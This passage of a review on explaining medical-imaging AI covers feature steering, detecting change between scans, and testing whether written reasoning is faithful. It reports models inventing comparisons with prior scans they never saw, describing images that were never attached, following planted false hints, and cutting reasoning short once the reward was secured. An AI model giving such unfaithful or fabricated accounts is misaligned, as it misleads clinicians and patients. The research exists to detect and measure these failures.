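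Bouzid and colleagues ran this test on MAIRA-2's best-named features with 7,906 chest X-ray studies. They added each feature's direction, multiplied by 10, to the model's activations and used a language model to compare the reports before and after. Even the most successful feature produced the intended change and no others in only 11.3% of reports. One feature was named "Immediate notification of findings by telephone upon discovery" and had an F1 of 0.86, so the name predicted very well when the feature would be active. In one report, increasing this feature added a pneumothorax and a second effusion but no mention of a telephone call.

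A failed intervention does not prove that the feature's name is wrong. The intervention may be too strong or too crude, or the report may already mention the effusion it was meant to add. Some side effects also match real disease patterns, since effusions and collapsed lung tissue often occur together. Still, a developer with results like these cannot tell radiologists that the named feature caused the sentence in the report.

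Bottleneck models need a further test. Changing the value for "consolidation" changes the diagnosis because the developer built the model that way, even if the value tracks the marker on a portable film instead of consolidation. The researcher therefore also has to test the model on two X-rays that differ only in whether they show consolidation. The consolidation value should change, and the others should stay much the same.

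Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, made such pairs for birds and everyday scenes, for example by changing a bird's belly from plain to striped. They checked whether the features matched to "striped" switched on. Larger autoencoders matched human labels better across ordinary images but tended to respond less reliably to these single changes. A developer who chose features by correlation alone could therefore pick the less faithful set.

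Medical image pairs are harder to make because software that erases a consolidation may also alter the vessels around it. A radiologist should therefore check the edited images. It is easier for developers to collect real cases in which a finding occurs without its usual companion, such as pneumothorax without a chest drain.

A model that passes both tests can offer the kind of contrast a colleague would. For the corrected ultrasound case, the screen could show: "Cancer 80%, mainly because of the spiculated margin. With a smooth margin, 25%." The radiologist can then check the margin.

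## Describing change since the last scan

A radiologist can check a spiculated margin on a single scan but needs an earlier scan to know whether the mass has grown. Xie and colleagues found that doctors often explain a result by comparing it with the patient's previous images, and some AI systems now attempt the same comparison. These systems have to separate differences caused by disease from differences in how the images were taken or measured.

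### What counts as a change

"Stable" is the hardest to apply of the five labels for interval change (new, worse, stable, improved and resolved). It means no meaningful change, and deciding what is meaningful takes judgement because two scans of the same patient are never identical. A shallow breath makes the lungs look paler and the heart wider. When a patient lies down, fluid that had pooled at the bottom of the chest spreads out behind the lung. The time between scans also matters, since a nodule that grows 3 mm in three months is more worrying than one that takes five years to grow as much.

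Cancer trials use a fixed rule called RECIST (Response Evaluation Criteria in Solid Tumours). The radiologist chooses up to five target tumours, with no more than two in any organ, and adds up their longest diameters. For lymph nodes, radiologists measure the short axis instead, as *Intra- and inter-observer variability in measurement of target lesions* explains. The disease has progressed if the sum is at least 20% and at least 5 mm above its lowest value so far in the trial. A new tumour also counts as progression, whatever the sum.

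Suppose a patient starts treatment with a 30 mm tumour in the liver and a 20 mm tumour in the lung. On the next CT they measure 35 mm and 23 mm:

change = (58 − 50) / 50 = 16%

Under RECIST, this patient has stable disease. A program that called any increase in the sum of tumor diameters "worse" could lead a doctor to stop a drug that is still working.

The rule allows a 16% rise because measurements vary. *Optimizing immune-related tumor response assessment* compared two sets of measurements for 30 melanoma patients, one made during a drug trial and the other later by a different radiologist. With a method based on the current RECIST rules, 95% of the differences were expected to fall between −21.8% and +16.1%. A change of reader could therefore account for nearly all of this patient's increase, even without any growth.

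A fixed threshold does not remove the problem. With a starting sum of 50 mm, a follow-up sum of 59 mm counts as stable disease and 60 mm counts as progression. *RECIST 1.1 assessments variability* shows a case in which two radiologists chose the same tumours and got the same starting sum, but disagreed at follow-up about whether the disease had progressed. *Impact of tumour size measurement inter-operator variability on model-based drug effect evaluation* warns that measurement differences can exceed 20% if a tumour has a blurred edge, there is only one target tumour, or different radiologists measure the scans.

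Tumours can also grow and still be classed as "stable". If the two tumours are roughly spherical, their combined volume has risen by more than half. An AI system should therefore report the measurements along with the category, for example "58 mm, previously 50 mm; stable by RECIST".

The choice of earlier scan matters as well. If the sum next reaches 61 mm, it has risen by only 5% since the last scan but by 22% since its lowest point, so the disease has progressed. A model that always compares a scan with the one before could output "stable" at every visit while the tumours kept growing. *MI-CXR* (Cho, Han and Do, 2026) tested a similar skill with multiple-choice questions about five chest X-rays of the same patient. Models often described the change between two visits plausibly but failed to combine the intervals into a consistent account of all five.

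### How a model compares two scans

Most of this research uses chest X-rays. A model that describes change has to do five things, although many models combine several of them in one network.

1. **Encode the scans.** An image encoder divides each X-ray into patches, often a 14 by 14 grid, and turns each patch into a list of numbers called features.
2. **Align them.** The model matches parts of the body across the two scans. It can crop the same named region from both, or use attention, in which each patch of the current scan draws information from the patches of the prior that seem most relevant.
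3. **Classify the change.** For each finding, it chooses a label such as "worse".
4. **Locate the change.** It marks the place on the image.
5. **Write the sentence.** A language model turns the result into words.

*GRCD* (Aranya, Najafirad and Desai, 2026) crops 25 regions from both scans. For each region, the model receives the prior features, the current features and the difference between them. If two features of the right lower lung go from (0.2, 0.7) to (0.6, 0.7), the difference is (0.4, 0). The difference shows that something changed but not whether the change is disease, so the model has to learn which differences radiologists describe as worsening. *CheXGround* (2026) also compares each region with the same region in the prior scan, then passes the results to a language model.

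BioViL-T, an encoder from 2023, uses attention instead. According to Zhou and colleagues, it joins the patches of both X-rays into one sequence and labels each patch with its position and source scan. Attention layers then update the current patches with information from the prior X-ray. The encoder keeps these updated patches alongside the original features of the current X-ray and discards the rest. If the patient has no prior X-ray, a learned placeholder takes its place.

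BioViL-T produces features, which a radiologist cannot read. Several later systems use it for the first two steps and add their own methods for the other three.

### TRACE and the value of locating a change

*TRACE* (Aranya and Desai, 2026) connects BioViL-T to the language model Vicuna-7B. Given two X-rays, it writes a sentence such as "Interval worsening of pneumothorax" and adds the coordinates of a box. Aranya and Desai trained it on 79,202 pairs from a Boston hospital, with labels that software extracted from the radiologists' reports.

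| Change | Share of the 22,553 test cases | Share that TRACE recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Worsened | 34.5% | 37.5% |
| Improved | 21.7% | 26.3% |
| Stable | 43.8% | 67.4% |

TRACE was right in 48.0% of cases, only slightly better than the 43.8% it would have scored by always answering "stable". It did much better on the heart's outline (68.8%) than on the right lung (45.3%), perhaps because a shifting border is easier to detect than a faint change in an opacity.

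Replacing Vicuna with another language model, Mistral-7B, while keeping the same encoder strongly affected how readily the system reported a change. The new version recognised 73.6% of worsening findings but only 15.7% of stable ones, for an overall accuracy of 45.0%. A radiologist reading "worsening" would need to know how often that version raises false alarms.

Of the TRACE boxes, 90.2% overlapped well with the reference box, but the reference boxes mark anatomical regions, not the findings themselves. In the paper's pneumothorax example, the box covers about a sixth of the image. The right lung was also the correct region in 77% of the test cases. A TRACE box can therefore show the radiologist which lung the sentence refers to, but it may not show where in that lung the change is.

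Aranya and Desai trained one version of their model without the prior scan and another without bounding boxes, and both answered "stable" for every test case. They conclude that a model can detect change only if it learns to compare scans and locate findings together.

A model needs the prior scan to detect a change, but the evidence that it also needs bounding boxes is weak. The paper's comparison includes two earlier models, CheXRelNet and CheXRelFormer, that classify change without outputting locations. Their accuracies were 46.8% and 49.3%, similar to TRACE's. CheXRelNet does use anatomical regions internally, so location information may still help.

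A model can also get stuck predicting "stable" for other reasons. In *Temporal Inversion for Learning Interval Change in Chest X-Rays*, Ko, Jeon and colleagues (2026) warn that this can happen if developers introduce certain training objectives too early, and they avoid it with a warm-up period. The TRACE experiment shows only that boxes helped one model with one training recipe, so other models may not need them.

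### Five kinds of change, unevenly represented

TRACE has no label for a finding that appears or disappears. *CheXTemporal* (Prakash, Gao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a dataset with all five categories of change and 11 types of chest finding. For the test set, physicians with radiology training compared X-rays from 197 patients without seeing the reports. For training, a language model compared pairs of written reports and produced 282,214 labels.

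The researchers used part of this larger set to train two models, a simple classifier and Prog-JEPA. Prog-JEPA turns the X-rays and a question such as "What is the progression of edema?" into a list of numbers, then picks the closest of five sentences, which range from "edema is new" to "edema is resolved". The table compares both models with BioViL-T, which received no extra training. The last three columns give F1 scores.

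| Change | Share of training labels | Test cases | BioViL-T | Simple classifier | Prog-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 10.8% | 97 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Worse | 23.1% | 286 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Stable | 52.0% | 509 | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Improved | 13.1% | 275 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Resolved | 1.1% | 72 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Average | | | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

Both trained models did worst on "resolved" and next worst on "new", the categories with the fewest training examples. Doctors need these categories because a new opacity may call for treatment and a resolved one may mean that treatment can stop. Across all categories, Prog-JEPA was right on 48.1% of these cases, compared with 41.1% for always answering "stable". Both trained models recognised some changes in every category without learning from boxes, which is further evidence against the claim about TRACE.

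Radiologists found the task hard too. A second radiologist labelled 305 of the cases and agreed with the first on only 54.8%. Of their disagreements, 78% were about whether a finding was stable or had changed. In just 11 cases, one chose improvement and the other chose deterioration. Part of a model's apparent error therefore comes from uncertainty about what counts as "stable".

A single label can also be too simple. In 251 of 461 cases where a finding affected at least two regions, the finding changed differently from one region to another. For example, an opacity might shrink in the left lung while a new one appears in the right.

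Prakash and colleagues tested location more strictly than Aranya and Desai did. They removed the signals that only indicated that a finding was present, then checked whether the remaining evidence of change fell inside the radiologists' boxes. Prog-JEPA scored 0.54 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. It reached 0.67 for worsening findings but stayed close to chance for improved, stable and new ones. A resolved finding may leave nothing to mark on the current image, so a display should mark the prior image as well.

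The median gap between the test scans was only 13 days. The results therefore mostly concern short-term change, such as fluid building up in a hospital patient, and are weak evidence about slow-growing nodules.

### Errors in labels taken from reports

Radiologists don't mention every finding in every report. If Monday's report describes a small effusion and Tuesday's leaves it out, software may label the effusion resolved. If Wednesday's report mentions it again, the software may label it new.

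In the public labels used to build TRACE, Aranya and colleagues found that 77% of findings that appeared or disappeared between scans had no statement of change attached. Even broken ribs and collarbones often disappeared from the labels and then reappeared. TRACE avoids these false changes by using only explicit statements that a finding has worsened, improved or stayed the same, so it has no examples of new or resolved findings.

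The researchers also found that 14% of the supposed before-and-after pairs were two X-rays from the same examination, because the radiographer had repeated the X-ray to get a better picture. They removed these pairs, along with any that contained an unsupported change, and kept 40,250 of the original 179,365. Adding the unsupported pairs back to the training data lowered some text scores by up to 15.6%.

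Some datasets also define change too narrowly. Medical-Diff-VQA has more than 130,000 training examples, but according to *Stateful Visual Encoders for Vision-Language Models* (2026), its answers mostly follow templates that list additional or missing findings. A model could do well on these questions by listing each scan's findings separately and comparing the lists, but this would not tell a radiologist whether an effusion present on both scans had doubled in size.

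### Swapping the scans

One way to test whether a model correctly detects the direction of change is to give it the two scans in reverse order. "Worse" should become "improved", and "stable" should stay the same. Ko and colleagues apply this idea in training, testing and everyday use. Their method, TILA, runs the model on the scans in both orders, swaps the "improved" and "worse" probabilities from the reversed run, and averages the two sets of probabilities.

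| | Improved | Stable | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct order | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Reversed order | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Reversed order, after swapping | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.40 |

In this invented example, the model gave worsening a fairly high probability when the scans were in the correct order, but rated worsening and improvement as equally likely when they were reversed. Averaging the two results lowers the probability of worsening. A radiologist could reasonably trust a change less if the model detected it in only one order.

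A model that always answers "stable" passes the test perfectly, so developers also need to check how many real changes it finds. The test is also limited because some diseases leave scars, so recovery does not always look like worsening in reverse. Ko and colleagues report gains on several datasets, but results were mixed when Prakash and colleagues tested TILA without further training. Its average F1 was higher than BioViL-T's on one public dataset (0.42 against 0.37) but lower on CheXTemporal (0.21 against 0.25).

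### Comparisons with scans the model never received

A report-writing model may describe an effusion as "unchanged" even when it has received only one X-ray. *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* (2025) traces this to the training data. Radiologists had earlier images when they wrote the reports, but developers often gave the model only the current one, so it learned to write comparisons without seeing the earlier images. Zhou and colleagues found words such as "prior" or "previous" in 47.3% of 2,461 reports in a standard test set.

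In *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation* (2023), 43.0% of a model's reports referred to a prior the model had never received. Deleting such sentences from the training reports cut these references by 99.8%, but it also lowered the model's clinical accuracy score by 4.0%. Deleting a sentence such as "the effusion is unchanged" also removes the finding that there is an effusion. Rewriting it as "there is an effusion" would keep that finding.

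Another remedy is to train the model to prefer reports without invented comparisons. *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation* (2024) counts these comparisons by searching each sentence for 43 words and word fragments, including "stable", "again" and "worse". The count matched the radiologists' count in 135 of 165 AI-written reports and was usually too high in the others. The search is therefore useful for flagging possible invented comparisons, but the word "stable" alone does not show whether a comparison is invented.

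These methods stop a model from inventing comparisons, but to make real ones, it needs the prior scan and a reliable way to handle patients who don't have one. When there is no prior, some developers substitute a copy of the current X-ray, which Zhou and colleagues warn could cause the model to treat one image as two examinations. A safer system would block any statement of change in these cases and print "No earlier scan available".

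### A change of position that looks like disease

Many models compare patches at fixed places on the two scans. If the patient leans slightly or breathes in less deeply, the same part of the lung can fall in a different patch. Zhou and colleagues list this among the main weaknesses of current systems, because many do not line up the scans first.

Comparing named regions lets the model match the right lower lung in both images even if it has moved. But cropping the correct region doesn't correct for a shallow breath, which can make that whole region look paler. A colleague would mention this, perhaps by writing "slightly paler, probably because of lower lung volumes". An AI explanation could show the date of each X-ray and whether the patient was standing or lying down, so the radiologist can judge whether the comparison is fair.

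### STRIVE and the scoring of change

*STRIVE* (Maeng, Kang and Suk, 2026) divides the work among separate AI agents. One determines which findings are present, another describes their severity and location, and a third labels the change. A set of rules removes contradictions, a language model writes the report, and a final agent checks it against the earlier agents' outputs. A developer can inspect each stage to find where an error began.

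The change agent uses the prior report, the time between scans and each finding's estimated probability on both dates, rather than comparing the X-rays directly. This is easy to inspect, but an effusion's probability may rise from 0.80 to 0.95 only because the second X-ray is clearer, not because the effusion is larger. If a finding is present and the change agent has given it no label, the rules label it "stable". A radiologist could not tell whether the system had found evidence of stability or had filled in a missing label.

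Maeng and colleagues train the change agent with a reward that gives partial credit. It averages three scores, for reporting any change status, for getting the direction right and for choosing the exact label. If a patient has one finding and the correct label is "increased", the formula gives these rewards:

| Agent's label | Any status | Direction | Exact label | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increased | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
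| New | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Stable | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Decreased | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers criticise earlier methods for treating a missed change and a reversed one as equally bad. In this simple case, their own formula does the same, since it gives "stable" and "decreased" equal rewards. A doctor would usually consider "decreased" the worse mistake, because it suggests that a failing treatment is working.

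It is also difficult to measure whether a completed draft describes change correctly. Older scores count the words describing change that the draft shares with the radiologist's report. Suppose the radiologist writes "The effusion is larger and the edema is unchanged", and the draft reads "The effusion is unchanged and the edema is larger". The draft gets full marks because both contain "larger" and "unchanged", even though it is wrong about both findings.

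Maeng and colleagues instead use a language model to extract each finding together with its change, then compare the pairs to compute a score called Longitudinal Change Concordance (LCC). The coarse version accepts "new" for "increased" because the direction is the same, while the fine version requires the exact label. On 2,058 test studies, STRIVE scored 0.394 on the coarse version and 0.283 on the fine one, about twice the best earlier results of 0.193 and 0.128.

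Removing the change agent lowered the coarse LCC from 0.394 to 0.148 but barely changed the GREEN score for the whole report, which fell from 0.342 to 0.337. A separate score is necessary because a developer who relied on GREEN could miss the loss of most of the correct comparisons. Like the other report scores, LCC treats the radiologist's report as correct. It also covers only one interval between scans, and a patient with cancer may have many scans.

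### CT, MRI and mammography

Most of this research uses chest X-rays, partly because large public collections pair them with reports. *CT-ΔBench* (2026) tests models that write reports on the differences between two CT scans. According to the paper, most previous systems use the earlier scan only as background for a report on the current one.

*A Vision–language Framework for Comparative Reasoning in Radiology* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) covers more types of scan. Its dataset contains more than 690,000 images from over 160,000 patients, including X-rays, CT, brain MRI and ultrasound. A language model split the reports into statements about particular body parts, findings and diseases, then wrote questions that required comparing two images. Many of the pairs came from different patients because there were too few repeat scans. The resulting model, MedReCo-VLM, answers questions about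 one finding at a time, such as whether a hazy area has spread.

On repeat CT scans of the same patient, MedReCo-VLM scored 13.0 to 27.9 percentage points higher than a general medical model, depending on the finding. In one example, MedReCo-VLM correctly reported that a hazy area had cleared, while the other model described it as worse. But on questions about lesion size, the advantage was only 2.0 points, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that exact measurement may need separate software. The model therefore cannot yet replace the measurements in the RECIST example, though it could help put them into words.

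In multiple sclerosis, doctors look for new or enlarging lesions on brain MRI to judge whether the disease is active. Software can align two brain MRIs more closely than two chest X-rays because the skull is rigid and the scans are three-dimensional. Small alignment errors can still produce false differences at the edges of the brain, and a different scanner can make old lesions more visible. The most useful output would be a numbered list of new lesions with matching views from both dates, so the radiologist can check each one.

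Some mammography findings are defined by comparison with a prior exam. A "developing asymmetry" is an area of denser tissue that is new, larger or more conspicuous than before. A model that receives only today's mammogram may detect the dense area but cannot show that it is developing.

### Generated before-and-after images

Software can also illustrate a change with an artificial image. Aranya and colleagues describe TiBiX, a system that writes reports from pairs of X-rays and can also create X-rays from reports, taking into account the time between visits. A similar tool could edit today's X-ray to show how the chest would look if an effusion had cleared.

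Such an image could help a developer test whether a statement of change is faithful. If the software removes only the effusion and the model still outputs "effusion worse", something other than the effusion must be causing that output.

A generated "before" image is much less useful to a radiologist reading a patient's scan. It shows a plausible earlier state, and the real one may have been different. It could also be mistaken for a real prior scan, so any generated scan should carry a clear label on the image itself and never appear in the patient's list of previous examinations.

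There is little evidence from clinicians for either real or artificial comparisons. Radiologists helped label CheXTemporal and review the questions for MedReCo-VLM, but the results for TRACE, Prog-JEPA and STRIVE come from comparing their output with labels or reports. These results don't show whether a radiologist would notice more real changes with the system's help, or would accept a false "stable" too easily. Researchers could test this by giving radiologists the same pairs of scans with and without the AI's description, including some wrong descriptions.

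## Written reasoning and whether it reflects the model

Some newer vision-language models, which take in images and text and produce text, write out their reasoning along with their answer, in the style of a radiologist talking through a scan. Their explanations can contain nearly everything Kaufman and Kirsh heard from radiologists, including the named finding, the alternatives and the hedges. But a model can produce such an explanation without having used that reasoning to reach its answer.

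### Training a model to write reasoning

Finished reports are poor examples of reasoning because radiologists leave out most of their search and doubts. *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (Myronenko, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an NVIDIA model trained partly on radiologists' spoken reasoning. Radiologists thought aloud while reading chest X-rays, software transcribed the recordings, and the radiologists corrected the text. A typical X-ray produced 7 to 12 minutes of audio and one or two pages of text.

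The researchers had only 100 such cases when they trained the model, so they had a language model rewrite 100,000 existing hospital reports in the same style. The rewriting added claims that weren't in the originals. In the paper's example, the original report describes a small pneumothorax, a chest drain, a little fluid, an opacity and an enlarged heart. The new version adds that the windpipe is open and that the ribs and collarbones look normal. The language model worked from the report, not the X-ray, so the training text includes some "observations" that no person is known to have made.

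Training had two stages:

1. **Imitation.** The model learned to predict each next word of the example text from the X-ray and the words so far.
2. **Reinforcement learning.** For each X-ray, the model wrote 16 versions of its reasoning, each ending in a list of labels. Software scored every version and adjusted the model to make the above-average ones more likely.

The score in the reinforcement learning stage was:

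reward = (labels in both lists / labels in either list) · format + length penalty

The two lists are the model's labels and the correct ones. Format is 1 if the reasoning and the answer are properly marked, and 0 otherwise. The penalty applies to texts under 400 tokens (words or parts of words) and approaches −1 for the shortest. Suppose the correct labels are effusion, enlarged heart and support devices, and the model lists effusion, support devices and pneumothorax. Two labels appear in both lists and four appear in at least one, so the first term is 2/4, or 0.5. The penalty for a 300-token text is −0.25, which leaves a reward of 0.25.

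Reinforcement learning raised the model's average F1 from 0.50 to 0.60 on an outside test set. But the reward doesn't depend on what the reasoning says, so a version that justifies "pneumothorax" by the edge of a collapsed lung gets no higher reward than one that justifies it by a chest drain. The researchers added the length penalty because without it the model soon cut its reasoning short once its list was correct, which suggests that it didn't need the full text to choose the labels.

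### One CT scan from search to conclusion

*NV-Reason-CT* (Myronenko, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to CT scans of the chest and abdomen. The model divides a block of the scan into 13,824 small cubes and passes each cube's features and position to a language model. Its training again included dictated readings and rewritten reports. For reinforcement learning, the researchers asked the model for structured reports and rewarded the right findings, headings and length. They acknowledge that the heading score does not assess whether the prose is clinically correct.

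In one of the paper's examples, the researchers asked for a full reasoning analysis of a chest CT. The model's text went through the scan in this order:

1. **Devices.** A catheter ends in the large vein above the heart, where it should.
2. **Right lung.** There is a large mass in the lower lobe, and part of the lobe has collapsed. Small calcifications can be a benign sign, but not beside such a large mass and so many enlarged lymph nodes.
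3. **Left lung.** Hazy patches are probably inflammation, although the scan cannot settle this.
4. **Lymph nodes.** Bulky nodes near the mass suggest that cancer has spread.
5. **Heart and vessels.** These are normal.
6. **Bones.** Several abnormally dense areas in the spine also suggest spread.
7. **Conclusion.** The overall pattern is suspicious for cancer that has reached the lymph nodes and bones.

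This reads much like a colleague's explanation, except that it mentions a "seven-vessel aortic arch" just before describing a normal three-vessel branching pattern. The paper also includes a structured report that the same model wrote from the same scan, and the two accounts are inconsistent.

| | Structured report | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Right lower lobe | Mass with smaller nodules around it | Mass with partial collapse and calcifications |
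| Hazy patches | Both lungs | Left lung |
| Spine | Soft-tissue mass that has destroyed the body of the T10 vertebra | Dense areas in several vertebrae, with no soft-tissue mass beside them |

The two accounts of the spine cannot both be right, which matters because a mass there could press on the spinal cord. The style of the texts doesn't show which one to believe. A radiologist could settle this by looking at T10.

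### What the reader studies measured

NVIDIA's researchers tested each model with two experienced radiologists and ten cases, two of them normal. In the chest X-ray study, the radiologists read each case unaided, then with a list of predicted labels, and then with the full reasoning and a structured report they could copy. The CT study omitted the list of labels. The ratings below are out of 5.

| | Chest X-ray | CT |
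|---|---|---|
| Average time without AI | About 5.5 minutes (abnormal cases) | 26.25 minutes |
| Average time with reasoning and report | About 2.5 minutes (abnormal cases) | 13.13 minutes |
| "The reasoning trace includes correct statements about key observations" | About 4.5 | 4.75 |
| "The AI identified a relevant finding I initially missed" | About 3.8 | 2.60 |

The radiologists mostly disagreed that labels alone saved time, because they still had to find and describe each abnormality. They rated their confidence about half a point higher with the full reasoning than with labels.

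These results are weak evidence about the reasoning itself. The ready-made report could explain most of the time saved, especially since normal X-rays, for which hospitals already have templates, took about as long with AI as without. Comparing reasoning plus a report with the report alone would have separated their effects. The radiologists also saw the reasoning only after they had read the same case, and the CT paper acknowledges that memory and reading order may have influenced the results.

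Neither study measured whether diagnoses became more accurate. The CT readers gave an average rating of 4.95 to the statement that the AI had not biased them towards wrong conclusions, but readers might not realize they had been misled.

### Testing whether the text drove the answer

The 2025 paper calls the chest model's rationales faithful, although its experiments measured labels, opinions and time. The 2026 paper is more careful, warning that a plausible explanation does not show how the model computed its answer.

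Reasoning does not always improve the answer. On one set of abdominal scans, the CT model's F1 was 0.766 when it answered directly and 0.753 when it reasoned first, though the researchers extracted the two sets of answers differently. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* that several models often did worse on medical image questions when they reasoned first, perhaps because an early visual mistake carried through the text. But accuracy does not show whether the written reasoning is faithful, because reasoning could determine every answer and still make the answers worse. Researchers test this more directly by changing the image, inserting a false hint or editing the reasoning.

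Occlusion can test text as well as heat maps. If the text mentions fluid at the bottom of the left lung but covering that area leaves the answer unchanged, the model probably did not depend on it. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) applies occlusion to heat maps from medical vision-language models, covering 256 patches of each X-ray one at a time. It also compares the maps with radiologists' outlines and with misplaced boxes. Every vision-language model failed at least one of the three checks, while ordinary chest X-ray classifiers passed all three. These checks tested heat maps, and a model's written reasoning could be more or less faithful than its map.

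Removing the whole image is a cruder test. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and other models about images without attaching them. On average, the models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time. When asked to diagnose missing medical images, Gemini 3 Pro named diseases more often than it answered "normal" or gave no diagnosis, so a failed upload could produce a false alarm.

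Four of the models also kept an average of 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on six sets of image questions when they weren't given the images. Asadi and colleagues then trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays. On new questions from the same collection, it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average, and some of its explanations were indistinguishable from the reference explanations. A correct answer with a detailed visual description is therefore weak evidence that a model used the scan. These results do not show that models ignore a scan when they have one.

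Developers can reduce the problem by training models to decline questions when the image does not support an answer. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that after ten models were trained this way, their rates of unsupported answers to blank or wrong images fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. The remaining failures involved real scans of the right type that were not the scans the questions were about. The trained models also declined some questions they should have answered.

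### Changing the reasoning

Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, tested two small medical models, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, on questions about X-rays, CT and MRI. Each model answered a question and gave its reasoning. Another language model then changed one clinical detail in that reasoning, such as "left" to "right", so that the text implied a different answer. The researchers gave the edited text back to the model either as a false hint presented as outside evidence, or where the model's own reasoning would go.

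| Share of answers that followed the edit | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|
| Edit given as outside evidence | 33.3% | 55.9% |
| Edit put in place of the model's own reasoning | 73.5% | 61.6% |
| The same, for presence or absence of a finding | 86.0% | 74.3% |
| The same, for left or right | 17.2% | 47.4% |

The false hints lowered MedGemma's accuracy from 71.8% to 47.6%. The model followed the same text slightly more often when the label attributed it to a senior radiologist (46.1%) than to a medical student (42.5%). A full hint test would also check whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint. If a hint changes the answer but the explanation cites only the lung, the explanation is unfaithful. Bhowal and colleagues collected only the answers at this step, so their figures show how easily a hint sways the models but not whether the models would disclose it.

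Edits to the model's own reasoning changed most answers, while harmless rewording changed at most 3.3% of them, so the content of the reasoning influences these models. The results for left and right come from only 29 and 38 questions, but they are worrying because a doctor could treat the wrong side.

An explanation can pass this test and still be unfaithful. A model could detect a chest drain, write "there is a pneumothorax" and then answer "yes" because of that sentence. Editing the sentence would change the answer, but the explanation would still omit the drain's role. The reasoning in this study averaged only 11 words for LLaVA-Med and 30 for MedGemma, so the figures may not apply to page-long reasoning.

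### Errors a reader can and cannot catch

*Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) tested radiologists and AI models on 50 difficult images. In August 2025, qualified radiologists scored 83%, trainees 45% and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. In a separate test, raising GPT-5's reasoning effort from low to high increased its score only from 25% to 26%, while its average response time rose from about 10 to 66 seconds.

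Those scores are now out of date. *ABRA* (2026) tests newer models on different tasks that involve operating radiology software. GPT-5.4 scored 0.98 out of 1 for marking findings when it received the correct findings, but 0.03 when it had to find them itself. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.00 and 0.02. Finding the abnormality was evidently still much harder for these models than using the software.

Datta and colleagues also classified the mistakes in the models' reasoning. The examples below are from GPT-5, and the last column describes how a radiologist might catch each one.

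| Error | Example | How to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed finding | Did not mention the ballooned end of a ureter | The text contains no claim to check |
| Invented finding | Reported cysts in two normal kidneys | Look at the kidneys |
| Wrong place | Saw a cyst in the middle of the chest but did not place it in the heart | Look at the cyst |
| Wrong meaning | Saw a raised collarbone but diagnosed a dislocated shoulder | Ask whether the finding supports the diagnosis |
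| Stopping too early | Diagnosed one brain disorder from a single feature and missed another | Consider the alternatives |
| Conclusion contradicts findings | Described overinflated lungs, then called the X-ray normal | Compare the two statements |

### Whether checkable claims are enough

The main argument for caution about written reasoning has three premises:

1. Fluent clinical language makes an explanation more plausible.
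2. A more plausible explanation increases a radiologist's trust in the answer.
3. This extra trust is deserved only if the text is faithful or the radiologist can check its claims on the image.

If all three are true, teaching a model to write like a radiologist can increase radiologists' trust in it without giving them a better reason to trust it.

The text-only model wrote convincing explanations of X-rays it never received, which supports the claim about fluency. The NVIDIA confidence ratings are weak evidence for the link between plausibility and trust, but Kayser (2025) found in *Language as Interface to Medical Image Representation Learning* that 85 clinicians preferred explanations in words and tended to over-rely on them.

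The premise about deserved trust is easier to dispute, because a radiologist can also trust a model that has performed well on similar patients. Most of the radiologists Ketabi surveyed would allow such a model into their workflow without an explanation. But that trust comes from the model's record, and written reasoning should not add to it unless the reasoning is itself good evidence.

A radiologist might reply that checkable claims are enough, since a colleague's explanation is not an exact record of thought either. If the text describes a mass at T10 and the radiologist sees one there, the patient has a mass at T10, whatever the model computed. *S-Chain* (Le-Duc, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) provides training data for this kind of explanation, consisting of 12,000 medical images on which experts linked each reasoning step to a marked region.

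This reply is convincing when the model cites findings that a radiologist can see and that support the diagnosis. NVIDIA's chest model once reported a pneumothorax that was not there and, when asked for its evidence, cited a chest drain. Whether or not the drain caused the error, the radiologist can reject the diagnosis because a drain does not prove a pneumothorax.

Developers need to know what caused a model's output, because a model that relies on chest drains to detect a pneumothorax may miss one in patients without a drain. They should therefore test whether the model's written reasoning is faithful, even if radiologists never see the results.

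Checking the text's claims also won't reveal findings the text leaves out, so the radiologist still has to search the whole scan. Checking takes time too, because a page of narration contains dozens of claims, many of them about normal anatomy. A short list of important findings, each linked to its place on the scan, would be more practical. For the CT example, the first entry could be "Possible soft-tissue mass at T10", with a link to the right slice.

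## Experiments comparing forms of explanation

Researchers test explanations by giving doctors AI advice, some of it wrong, in different forms. They need separate results for right and wrong advice, because an explanation that simply makes doctors agree with the AI more often will raise their accuracy when the AI is right and lower it when the AI is wrong.

Following wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. If the AI is right in a share p of the cases, a group's overall accuracy is:

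accuracy = p · R + (1 − p) · W

R is the group's accuracy when the advice is right, and W is its accuracy when the advice is wrong. Researchers often choose p, the proportion of cases in which the advice is right, so they influence whether a persuasive explanation looks helpful or harmful overall.

### Boxes and typical cases

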